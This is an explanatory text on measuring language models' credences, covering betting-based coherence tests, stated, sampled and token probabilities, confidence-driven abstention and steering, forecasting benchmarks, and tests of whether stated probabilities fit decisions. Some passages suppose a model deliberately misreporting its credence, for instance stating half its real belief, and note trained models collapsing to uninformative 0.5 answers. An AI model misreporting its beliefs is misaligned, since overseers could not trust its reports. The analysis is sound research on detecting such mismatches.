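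Afriat's theorem concerns whether a single utility function could explain a set of purchases. Suppose a model has 12 dollars to spend on apples and loaves. When apples cost 1 dollar and loaves 2, it buys 2 apples and 5 loaves. When the prices are reversed, it buys 5 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for 9 dollars and had money left over, so each choice implies that it prefers the basket it bought. No utility function fits both choices. One measure of the inconsistency is how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears, which here is a quarter, from 12 dollars to 9. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent on this measure, and more consistent than people, although a test of this kind is fairly easy to pass with only two goods and few budgets.

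Shopping choices don't reveal beliefs, but a theorem that Echenique and Saito published in 2015 applies to choices that depend on both beliefs and utilities. Suppose a model divides a budget between money it will get if it rains and money it will get if it stays dry. A dollar for rain costs 60 cents, a dollar for dry weather costs 40 cents, and the model buys more of the rain money. If an extra dollar is never worth more to the model when it has more money, this choice requires a credence in rain of at least 0.6. Both prices then change to 50 cents, and the model buys more of the dry-weather money, which requires a credence in rain of at most 0.5. No single credence fits both choices under any utility function that meets the assumption about extra dollars. The theorem gives a condition that extends this reasoning to any number of choices and states.

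This test comes closer than a single bet to solving the earlier problem, in which one price fitted several credences, because the experimenter doesn't need to know how much the subject values money. But it assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the subject in every state, so Anna the ice cream seller might fail it without being irrational. Echenique and Saito have a weaker version for such cases. Andrews found no published test of this kind on a language model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) comes close, testing stated probabilities without assuming a particular utility function.

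Andrews recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, since it isn't obvious that a model should give the same probabilities in different roles. Within a role, probabilities that change with the wording of a question do count as violations.

Passing such a test wouldn't show that the probabilities are sensible, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent. It also wouldn't show that they are the model's beliefs, especially if developers use the tests in training, which Andrews also suggests. Dragonevskiy trained small models to avoid Dutch books and greatly reduced the profit from betting on a claim and its negation. In half the runs, however, the models settled into uninformative answers. A model that assigns 0.5 to every claim and to its negation can't lose that bet. Adding a training term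 for calibration prevented the collapse.

### Measuring someone who is partly irrational

A model that fails these tests might still have credences, as do people who make the choices Allais described. The philosopher Sven Neth thinks a good method should be able to measure such credences. His *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) proves a theorem that uses only bets with the same two prizes, one better and one worse. As in Savage's theory, the bets Anna prefers show which events she finds more likely.

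Neth keeps Savage's requirements that the size of the prizes doesn't matter, that Anna isn't indifferent to everything and that she can divide events finely. But she has to rank only these two-prize bets, without cycles in her ranking, and two weaker conditions replace the sure-thing principle. First, she must not prefer a gamble between the two prizes to getting the better one for certain, or prefer getting the worse one for certain to the gamble. Second, if she would rather bet on rain than on snow, she must still prefer the bet on rain when both bets also pay in a third case, with neither rain nor snow. If she meets all these conditions, exactly one probability function matches her ranking.

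A person's credence in rain can be measured with a lottery of a hundred tickets that she considers equally likely to win. If she would rather bet on rain than on 70 of the tickets for the same prize, but would rather bet on 71 tickets than on rain, her credence is between 0.70 and 0.71. More tickets make the measurement finer. The result is the same even if she makes Allais's choices or finds careers as a doctor and a rock star impossible to compare.

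Asking for a choice between two bets would suit language models better than most of the betting methods described so far. The experimenter doesn't have to explain odds, utility functions or penalties, and the model doesn't have to calculate an expected value. A model that ignores the size of a penalty might still choose consistently, but if its choice depends on which bet comes first in the prompt, its choices don't provide a ranking.

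Measuring credences with bets requires a subject who prefers one prize to the other. Neth discusses Eriksson and Hájek's example of a Zen monk who is indifferent to all outcomes. By Savage's definition, the monk has no credences. But if credences are real states of mind that preferences merely help to measure, he may have credences that none of his choices will reveal. Herrmann and Levinstein worry that a language model may be in the same position. An experimenter could ask the monk to pretend that he wants the prize, and if he played along carefully, his choices would be as informative as anyone's. She could also ask him how likely he thinks rain is, although he has nothing to gain from answering accurately.

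## Stated confidence, repeated sampling and token probabilities

Without offering prizes, an experimenter can ask a model how sure it is, count how often it gives a particular answer when asked the same question repeatedly, or look at the probabilities it computes for the next token. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates all three techniques with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

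### One claim, three numbers

To get a stated probability, she asks the model how confident it is that Fincher directed the film. If it writes "75%", she records 0.75. To use repeated sampling, she asks who directed the film in 100 fresh contexts. If 95 of the answers name Fincher, she records 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 name Sofia Coppola and 25 name Quentin Tarantino, she records 0.40. To get a token probability, she shows the model the claim, asks "True or False?" and records the probability of "True" as the next token.

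If the answer is a single token and the program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the share of "True" answers over many trials approaches the probability of "True". In practice, sampling and token probabilities give different numbers because they are used with different questions. An open question lets the model name anyone, while a true-or-false question already names Fincher.

A model's stated probabilities can differ from both its token probabilities and the results of repeated sampling, because a model can express doubt in two ways. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that is 80 percent confident that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*. The model could give that title a probability of 0.8 and other titles the rest, or it could be certain to write that the answer is *Cowboy Carter* and that it is 80 percent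 sure. In the second case, sampling would suggest a credence of 1. Hase and colleagues point out that nobody knows which way a given model uses. Post-training encourages models to state their uncertainty or to leave it out, and on some tests it makes token probabilities less accurate.

Sampling also assumes that how often a speaker gives an answer matches her credence in it, which would be false of many people. Suppose Anna has credence 0.6 that Fincher directed the film and 0.4 that Tarantino did. If she wants to be right, she will say "Fincher" every time, even if she forgets each conversation. A hundred trials would then suggest that she is certain. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, call the corresponding assumption about models "sampling faithfulness", and say that studies based on sampling usually make it without mentioning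 it.

They compared the techniques on a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, using 1,500 short factual questions. Stated and token probabilities were nearly always close to 1, whether or not the answer was right. A right answer got a higher stated probability than a wrong one only 56 percent of the time, where chance would be 50. The figure was 60 percent for token probabilities and 83 percent for the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. But the sampling estimates changed by 0.16 on average when Matta and colleagues paraphrased questions from another set.

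### From tokens to propositions

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but a credence is a probability for a proposition, which many different sentences can express. The probability of any one of those sentences is far too low to use as the credence, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A sentence of fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a probability of about 0.00001. The same proposition would also get a lower credence when expressed in a long sentence than in a short one.

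Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, start from the answer to a question instead. They ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and look at the probability that the next token is "yes":

$$cr(p)=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{Is it the case that }p?).$$

In an invented example, "yes" has a probability of 0.50, other expressions of agreement such as "yeah" and "indeed" have 0.10 in total, and "no" has 0.15. The remaining 0.25 goes to replies that avoid the question, for example by saying that an AI language model can't address such issues. The formula gives a credence of 0.50, which is too low because the model can also agree in other words. Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing. This sum, which they call $as(p)$ for "assent", is 0.60 here.

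This is still too low, because it treats evasive replies as if they were doubts about the claim. A model might refuse to discuss something it is sure of. The final definition compares assent only with dissent, $ds(p)$:

$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}.$$

In the example, this is $0.60/0.75=0.80$. An experimenter who counts only "yes" and "no" gets 0.77, and Hofweber and colleagues think this approximation may be good enough in practice. She could also instruct the model to answer only "yes" or "no", but they prefer not to make that part of the definition, because it changes the text the model responds to.

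The ratio doesn't show how much of the model's output it describes. If assent has a probability of 0.018, dissent has 0.002 and nearly everything else is some version of "it depends", the credence is still 0.9. An experimenter should therefore report the total probability of assent and dissent along with the ratio.

Hofweber and colleagues read an answer such as "I am quite sure that $p$" as "$p$, and I am quite sure of it", and count only the first half as assent. They want to ask whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence, which would be difficult if those expressions helped to define the credence. They also limit the definition to what they call revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers. The definition would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

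### Wordings and labels

When a question is open-ended, the probability of an answer is also split among its wordings. Suppose "David Fincher" has a probability of 0.30, "Fincher" 0.20 and "It was Fincher" 0.10, while "Quentin Tarantino" has 0.35. The most probable single wording is "Quentin Tarantino", but the wordings that mean Fincher add up to 0.60. Matta and colleagues deal with this by having a language model group the sampled answers by meaning. If it groups them wrongly, the measured credence will be wrong as well.

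Numbered options avoid most of this problem, but a model may prefer a certain label or position regardless of which answer is there. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* ran GPT-4o 20 times on the same questions, shuffling the answers among four positions. The model's accuracy and confidence varied with the arrangement. Averaging over the arrangements should remove most of the effect of position.

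For yes-or-no questions, experimenters can check the result by asking about the negation. If the ratio is 0.8 for "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and 0.5 for "Fincher did not direct *Fight Club*", the model may just be biased toward "yes". The definition doesn't correct for this. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately don't require assent to the negation to match dissent from the claim, since they regard that as a standard of rationality and not as part of what a credence is. That is reasonable for people, who can have incoherent credences, but a model's tendency to say "yes" will look like irrational belief unless the experimenter tests for it separately.

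### Keeling and Street's doubts

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers write that a model is 80 percent confident of something, they generally mean it literally. The phrase can't just be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence about all sorts of claims, not only about the next token. It also doesn't seem to refer only to useful numbers that engineers have trained the model to produce, because researchers say they want honest models, and some worry that a model could imitate a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model might have a confidence of its own that differs from the one it states.

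Whether models have credences is a separate question. Keeling and Street take credences to be mental states that help cause behavior. On their view, a model's credences would be the same kind of state as a person's, despite the different hardware. A model's reports of confidence are weak evidence that it has credences, because it learned to imitate people who say how sure they are. A better argument would be that credences explain what models can do. For example, GPT-4 could move through a simulated environment by typing commands and then describe the layout. Perhaps it had degrees of confidence about where things were, but it may instead have relied on statistical patterns in text.

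Researchers can also use a model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. Keeling and Street reply that this would be possible even if the activations recorded desires, as long as those desires were correlated with the truth. A record of what is true also need not come in degrees, as credences do. They conclude that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

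Hofweber and colleagues also require that a belief be defective if it is false. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained are defective only if they lead to bad predictions of text. On their view, such a model therefore generally has no beliefs, and the number their formula would produce for it isn't a credence. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can change what the internal states are for, turning them into beliefs.

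Even if models have credences, the three techniques may not measure them. Keeling and Street object to stated probabilities because sampling involves chance, so the same model could have given a different number. Collecting many reports helps, but the result then depends on how the experimenter draws the samples.

She can set the temperature, $T$, by which the program divides every token's score before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "Fincher" 0.6 and "Tarantino" 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5 the program in effect squares both numbers and rescales them, so that "Fincher" gets $0.36/(0.36+0.16)$, or about 0.69. At a temperature of 2 it gets about 0.55. Another setting, top-$p$, discards unlikely tokens and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 only "Fincher" would remain,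 and the model would name him 100 times out of 100.

A model's credence shouldn't depend on sampling settings that the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, which is typical in training, and no cutoff on which tokens can be sampled. This deals with the distortion from the settings, but they still see no explanation of why the share of answers should match the model's credence.

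They consider the same three formulas for token probabilities as Hofweber and colleagues, but reject the last one too. The ratio includes "yes" and "no" because these express attitudes toward the claim, and it leaves out irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". But "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" also express such attitudes, so there is no good reason to leave them out. If they are included, it is unclear how to combine a probability of 0.70 for "yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably". An experimenter could count "probably" as 70 percent of a "yes", but she would then be relying on the meaning of the model's words, as with a stated probability.

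This often won't matter much. If "probably" has a probability of 0.01, the result is nearly the same however the experimenter counts it. Keeling and Street's other objection is harder to dismiss. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and neither wording is more correct than the other. Averaging over several wordings would reduce the influence of each, but the experimenter would still have to choose which ones to include.

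### Confidence and the decision to answer

We can test whether these numbers measure anything inside a model by checking whether they predict its behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton University, uses confidence to predict when a model will decline to answer. It covers four models that answered without first reasoning in writing, so its results may not apply to newer models that do.

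In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to decline. The researchers recorded the token probability of the option the model chose. They then showed the model the question and its answer again and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The second phase added a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o, the main model in the study, declined 56.6 percent of the questions and answered 69.1 percent of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7 percent of all questions in the first phase. Its token probabilities from the first phase predicted which questions it would decline. Their effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. At a confidence of about 77 percent, GPT-4o was as likely to answer as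 to decline.

The third phase tested cause and effect by steering Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose activations the researchers could change. They took the model's average activations on 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and subtracted its average activations on 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Then they added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model declined to answer 66.5 percent of them at the strongest setting toward low confidence and 7.0 percent at the strongest setting toward high confidence.

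The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attributed 67.1 percent of the effect of steering to a shift in confidence away from declining and toward the four answers, and 26.2 percent to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The model always chose the most probable of the five options, so moving probability from the fifth option to the others is almost the same as making it decline less often. The researchers also selected the high- and low-confidence questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of declining. The direction they found could therefore represent readiness to answer, as well as confidence that the answer is true. Steering shows that something in the middle layers controls whether the model answers, but it doesn't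 settle whether that something is a credence.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to decline if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they would decline. But GPT-4o was too cautious. When its confidence was 80 percent, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46 percent. Gemma hardly reacted to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

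In all four models, adding the confidence ratings to token probabilities improved predictions of whether the model would decline to answer, although the ratings were worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Adding token probabilities to the ratings also improved these predictions. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

Both measures could still be imperfect readings of a single credence, because two noisy measures of the same quantity can each improve a prediction of behavior that depends on it. In the study, a probe of Gemma's activations just before it answered accounted for 39 percent of the variation in its confidence ratings and 58 percent of the variation in its token probabilities. If one internal quantity lay behind both measures, and their errors were independent, the correlation between them should be about $\sqrt{0.39\times0.58}$,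 or 0.48. The study's other figures for Gemma imply a correlation of about 0.35. So the two measures probably have a common source, but each seems to contain something that the other lacks.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines when a model computes the confidence it states. According to a summary in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model does this automatically while it answers, stores the result at positions near the answer and retrieves it when asked. The second paper also describes tests in which stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although probes of the same model's activations could. A model can therefore contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

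These findings answer some of Keeling and Street's doubts. Stated confidence varies only partly by chance, since it predicts a later decision. The findings also begin to explain how an internal state could affect both what a model says and its token probabilities. The right temperature remains unclear. The researchers chose a temperature of 4.1 for GPT-4o because it made the probabilities match the model's accuracy. With two options, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.75. The rescaled probabilities predicted when the model declined to answer much better than the original ones did, which counts against treating a temperature of 1 as the natural choice. The problem of wording also remains, since Gemma needed a special prompt.

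### Calibration and belief

Many studies judge a model's confidence by its calibration, but a model can be well calibrated without having any opinion about the individual claims. GPT-4o answered 63.7 percent of the questions correctly in the first phase of the abstention study. A program that assigned 63.7 percent confidence to each of those answers would have been perfectly calibrated. Matta and colleagues make this point about constant predictions in general.

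Forecasts of real events are a harder test, because a model can't have read the outcome in its training data. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. When the models were more than 90 percent confident, they were wrong between 15 and 32 percent of the time. Nel also reports a calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but this is probably misleading. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50 on 299 of the 300 questions, but its other scores imply that it answered "yes" only about 70 times. It seems to have reported its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. If so, the calibration error treats its confidence in "no" as confidence in "yes".

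Forecasts have improved quickly since then. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best language model had a Brier score of 0.102 in October 2025, 0.017 worse than the superforecasters' score (lower is better). By July 2026, the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

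On questions taken from prediction markets, a system can do well by repeating the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that models converge on the price whenever they can see it. Copying the price is compatible with belief, since someone who trusts the market may sincerely adopt its price as her credence. But a program that repeated the price without representing anything about the event would get the same score.

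*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested models on 287 questions as of July 1, 2026. The models could search only for material published before that date, and market prices were kept out of their search results. On the 54 questions that also had a market price, the best models did about as well as the market, so they no longer need to copy it to match it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but their calibration errors on the full set were 0.058 and 0.110, respectively. Without search, every model did worse than the market, so the good forecasts reflect what the models found and how they weighed it, in addition to anything they had learned in training.

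Bad calibration doesn't rule out belief either, since overconfident people still have beliefs. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a model that estimated its chances of settling 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate was 0.617, but it settled only 9, or about 10 percent. Always saying 0.5 would have earned a better Brier score. Yet the model ranked the problems fairly well. When a conjecture it settled was compared with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71 percent of the time. The model may have had a real but inflated opinion of its chances, or it may have recognized which problems were easier and attached numbers that sounded right. Its choices could help tell these apart, for example if it had to decide between trying a conjecture and doing something else with a known chance of success.

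## Testing stated probabilities against decisions

Checking a model's stated probabilities against its choices is hard because a choice also depends on what the chooser values. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30 percent chance of heart disease and then diagnoses heart disease. The model may not have acted on the 30 percent, or it may treat a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. Pal and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity by telling models what to value, but a model that bets badly may have ignored the instruction.

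In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (also circulated as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*), Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a nearly rational agent with any utilities at all could believe the stated probability and still act as the model does. If not, the stated probability can't be the belief behind the model's action, at least if the model is nearly rational. The approach offers a way to measure one of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, that a system must use its beliefs when it acts.

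"Belief" here means only a probability that plays a certain role in choices, but this is hard to convey. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman imagines a talk on medical decisions by language models. The audience objects to the word "beliefs", then to each term the speaker replaces it with, from "subjective distributions" to "pseudo-probability vectors". In a comment under the post, Hullman says she has never seen anyone object to attributing beliefs to idealized rational agents.

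### A nearly rational agent

Yamin and colleagues use a perturbed utility maximizer as their standard. This agent chooses the probability of taking each action by weighing expected utility against a penalty that depends on those probabilities. Requiring an agent to always take the action with the highest expected utility would be too strict, since people and language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions.

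Suppose Anna is a doctor with credence $p$ that a patient is ill. Action $a$ has a utility of $u(a,1)$ for her if the patient is ill and $u(a,0)$ if the patient is healthy, so its expected utility is

$$v_a(p)=p\,u(a,1)+(1-p)\,u(a,0).$$

She takes each action with some probability $q_a$, and she picks the whole set of probabilities $q$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a q_a\,v_a(p)-C(q).$$

The cost $C$ is strictly convex, which means that the cost of a blend of two different sets of probabilities is always lower than the average of their costs. This typically makes $C$ high when Anna is almost certain to take one particular action. She will then sometimes take a worse action, but less often when more is at stake.

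With one common choice of $C$, the solution is softmax, the formula that turns a transformer's scores into token probabilities, applied here to expected utilities. If Anna's credence in the illness is 0.3, and a correct verdict is worth 1 to her and a wrong one nothing, she diagnoses it about 40 percent of the time. That falls to about 2 percent if a correct verdict is worth 10.

The utilities and the cost must be the same for every patient. Anything Anna knows about a patient can affect her choice only through $p$.

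### Information missing from the number

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 percent chance of being ill. In one group of 100, 50 are ill, and the model diagnoses the illness in all 100. In the other group of 100, 10 are ill, and the model diagnoses nobody. The model isn't given the true diagnoses, but it responds to something in the evidence that distinguishes the groups. Overall, it diagnoses the illness in 50 of the 60 ill patients (83 percent) and 50 of the 140 healthy ones (36 percent).

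Anna could not have done this with a credence of 0.3 in every patient's illness. The same credence gives her the same expected utilities, and therefore the same probability of making a diagnosis, whether or not the patient turns out to be ill:

$$P(a\mid p,\text{ill})=P(a\mid p,\text{healthy})=q_a(p).$$

Yamin and colleagues test whether a model's answers meet this condition, which they describe as the stated probability being sufficient for the decision. A model fails if its actions carry information about the outcome that its stated probability leaves out. In the example, the model must have used information about the patients that its stated 30 percent did not reflect.

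Its stated probabilities are still perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 200 patients are ill. The sufficiency test can therefore detect a mismatch that a calibration test misses. The sufficiency test also doesn't require good calibration, so an overconfident doctor passes as long as her actions depend on her overconfident numbers. Attitudes to risk don't matter either. Anna may exaggerate small probabilities or mind losses more than gains, provided that her evaluation of each action depends on the patient only through $p$.

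The rule that utilities can't vary with the evidence is more debatable. A doctor might think it worse to miss a disease in a patient of 40 than in one of 90. If, among patients she gave the same probability of disease, the younger ones were also ill more often than the older ones, she would fail the test even though her stated probabilities were sincere.

But if utilities could depend on the evidence in any way, no model could fail the test, because one could always assign it a preference for diagnosing exactly the patients it did diagnose. Wilder, one of Yamin's co-authors, writes in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalize any behavior, so attributing beliefs is useful only relative to some standard of what a rational agent would do.

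### Choices that follow the number

A model can pass the sufficiency test even if its rate of diagnosis rises and then falls as its stated probability of illness increases. For example, it might diagnose the illness in 10 percent of patients when it states a probability of 20 percent, in 60 percent when it states 50 percent, and in 30 percent when it states 80 percent. Anna could not show this pattern if her only options were to diagnose the illness or rule it out. The difference in expected utility between the two options is linear in $p$, so as her credence rises, diagnosis becomes either steadily more attractive or steadily less attractive, and her rate of diagnosis can't change direction.

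With more than two actions, the argument needs a little algebra. Let $d_a=u(a,1)-u(a,0)$ be the amount by which action $a$ turns out better if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Anna uses the probabilities $q$ at credence $p$ and $q'$ at a higher credence $p'$. Since each set is the best one at its own credence,

$$\sum_a q_a v_a(p)-C(q)\;\ge\;\sum_a q'_a v_a(p)-C(q'),$$

$$\sum_a q'_a v_a(p')-C(q')\;\ge\;\sum_a q_a v_a(p')-C(q).$$

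Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves

$$(p'-p)\sum_a (q'_a-q_a)\,d_a\;\ge\;0.$$

As her credence in illness rises, Anna must shift toward actions that are more useful when the patient is ill. The average of $d_a$, weighted by how often she takes each action, cannot fall. Because $C$ is strictly convex, this average must rise whenever her choices change.

The experimenter doesn't know a model's $d_a$. Yamin and colleagues therefore sort its answers into groups by stated probability and have a computer look for any values of $d_a$ that make the average rise at every step where the choices change. This search is generous. Suppose a model can also defer, and chooses as follows:

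| Stated probability | Diagnoses | Defers | Rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 80% | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The rate of diagnosis still goes up and then down. But if $d_a$ is 1 for diagnosing, 0.8 for ruling the illness out and 0 for deferring, the averages are 0.58, 0.66 and 0.70, and the model passes. With these values, ruling out the illness is more attractive, compared with deferring, when the patient has it than when the patient doesn't. Those are odd preferences for a doctor, but the test allows them because it sets no limits on what an agent may want.

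### What a pass would mean

Passing both tests is necessary for a nearly rational agent to fit the data, and Yamin and colleagues prove that it is also enough by constructing such an agent. The agent believes the probability the model states and, at each stated probability, takes each action as often as the model does. The monotone pattern guarantees that some cost makes these choices optimal, because numbers that never fall can serve as the slopes of a bowl-shaped curve, from which the cost can be calculated. This cost is convex but may not be strictly convex. Sufficiency guarantees that the agent's actions have the same relationship to the outcomes as the model's.

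The constructed agent is guaranteed to match only the model's stated probabilities, the model's actions and the patients' outcomes. Suppose a model gives every patient a 30 percent chance of illness and diagnoses the men but not the women, although the two groups are ill equally often. The model passes the test, because an agent that chose whom to diagnose by tossing a coin would produce the same figures.

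A model could also pass while deliberately misreporting, for example by always stating half its real credence. If it diagnoses an illness whenever its real credence is above 0.5, then at a credence of 0.6 it says "30 percent" and makes the diagnosis. Each stated number corresponds to exactly one credence, so no information is lost, and diagnoses become more common as the stated number rises. Its answers look just like those of an honest agent who diagnoses the illness at any probability above 25 percent because missing a case would be so bad.

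A model that lied more thoroughly could state a false probability and then act on it. Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests can rule out a stated probability as a rational agent's belief but cannot confirm it as one.

### Four models and four diagnoses

The experiment tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks. One task used cases from hospital records of heart disease, and another used cases from a US telephone survey that asked about diabetes. The other two used networks of probabilities that a specialist in pediatric medicine had built to link symptoms to fever and to colic in crying infants. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers ran every case five times.

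A typical prompt described a man between 50 and 69, in the hospital, with a certain abnormality in his heart tracing. In one context, the model stated the probability that he had heart disease. In another, it first said whether it could make a decision, then what it would decide if it had to. The researchers counted a "no" to the first question as deferring. The prompts specified no payoffs, so the model had to supply its own.

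All 16 pairings of a model with a task failed the sufficiency test. Yamin and colleagues estimated how much information the action carried about the outcome once the stated probability was known, and the estimate was reliably above zero in every pairing. To see how much this mattered, they had a statistical program predict each action from the stated probability alone, and then from the stated probability and the true outcome. The table shows the percentage by which adding the outcome reduced the program's prediction error.

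| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 22.8 | −2.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

With high reasoning, GPT-5's stated probabilities left out little information on three of the four tasks, and less than with minimal reasoning on all four. Knowing the outcome improved predictions of the actions in 12 of the 16 pairings by an amount clearly above zero. The two measures did not always agree: Llama's actions on the colic task had the highest information estimate of all, but knowing the outcome barely helped to predict them.

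Recalibrating the stated probabilities to match how often patients were ill did not remove the problem. For GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease, recalibration raised the information estimate from 0.08 to 0.33. A likely reason is that recalibration merges neighboring values and so loses distinctions the model had expressed.

In a February 2026 version of the paper, the researchers also gave the program each patient's evidence, in case the models valued a correct diagnosis more for some patients than for others. The improvements mostly shrank, but 12 remained statistically significant, and the researchers took these as signs of a further inconsistency. That interpretation seems doubtful because the models saw only the evidence. Once a program takes all of it into account, the models' choices can't add information about the outcome. The remaining improvements must come from chance or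 from the program failing to use the evidence fully.

The models did better on monotonicity. Their choices shifted strictly in step with the stated probabilities in 9 of the 16 pairings, violated the condition in one, and showed neither result in the other six. In the February version, which compared actions two at a time, choices between "yes" and "no" followed the stated probability everywhere except in Llama's answers about diabetes. The violations in all other pairings involved deferring. So the stated probabilities mostly ranked patients in the same order as the decisions did, even where they were incomplete.

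These models date from 2025. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* repeats the sufficiency test on newer ones, using a credence inferred from many answers instead of a single stated probability. It measures violations on its own scale, relative to how common the outcome is. The average violation on that scale was below 5 percent for the most capable models.

### Numbers that disagree with each other

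Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities fit together. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 60 percent chance of high blood pressure, and that the chance of heart disease is 40 percent with high blood pressure and 10 percent without it. Its overall probability of heart disease should then be $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.1=0.28$. In general, if $z_1,z_2,\ldots$ are the possible values of the missing fact, the law of iterated expectation requires

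$$P(\text{ill})=\sum_j P(\text{ill}\mid z_j)\,P(z_j).$$

The models usually missed this total by far more than a conventional statistical program trained on the true probabilities did. No model was consistently the best. Models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities were not reliably better at making those probabilities add up, which is possible because an agent can act faithfully on probabilities that contradict each other.

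A credence also shouldn't depend on how someone will score it. When the prompt said that answers would be scored by squared error, GPT-5's answers with high reasoning typically changed by about 0.07, which is less than the 0.09 they varied when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Llama's changed by about 0.22. Yamin and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Ronayne and colleagues in which more than half the human participants failed a test of the same principle.

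The researchers also announced a score based on absolute error, which should have changed the answers of anyone trying to score well. A forecaster with credence 0.7 who reports $x$ expects an absolute error of $0.7(1-x)+0.3x$, which is lowest at $x=1$, so she should report 100 percent. GPT-5's answers with high reasoning changed by only about 0.06. This is more evidence that a scoring rule in a prompt doesn't work as an incentive.

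### Asking without changing the choice

Economists who compare people's beliefs with their choices have to worry that asking people about their beliefs will change their choices. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. In an experiment Croson published in 2000, players contributed less if they had to say what they expected the others to contribute. Wilcox and Feltovich discuss this result in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*. They did not find the effect in a similar experiment of their own, and could not fully explain the difference.

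Rutström and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking players for their beliefs changed how they played a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. The change appeared only in the early rounds, only for players with very unequal payoffs, and only when the experimenters used a scoring rule instead of simply asking what the player expected.

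According to Bauer and Wolff (2018), when people are asked for their beliefs after they choose, those who think about what their particular opponent is doing tend to adjust the belief they report to fit the action they took. Bauer and Wolff suspect that no method of asking is entirely free of bias.

With a language model, Yamin and colleagues could avoid both problems by asking for the probability and the decision in separate fresh contexts. Neither answer could influence the other, and both came from the same subject.

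When the probability and the decision come from separate contexts, the model may reason differently in each and reach a different number. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* confirms that a model's stated probability depends partly on the reasoning it happened to write first. If a model's usual credence is 0.4 for one patient and 0.2 for another, but any single answer can be off by 0.1 in either direction, it may state a probability of 0.3 for both. The first patient is still more likely to be ill and, because the decision is made in a separate context, more likely to get a diagnosis, so the model fails the sufficiency test even though it concealed nothing.

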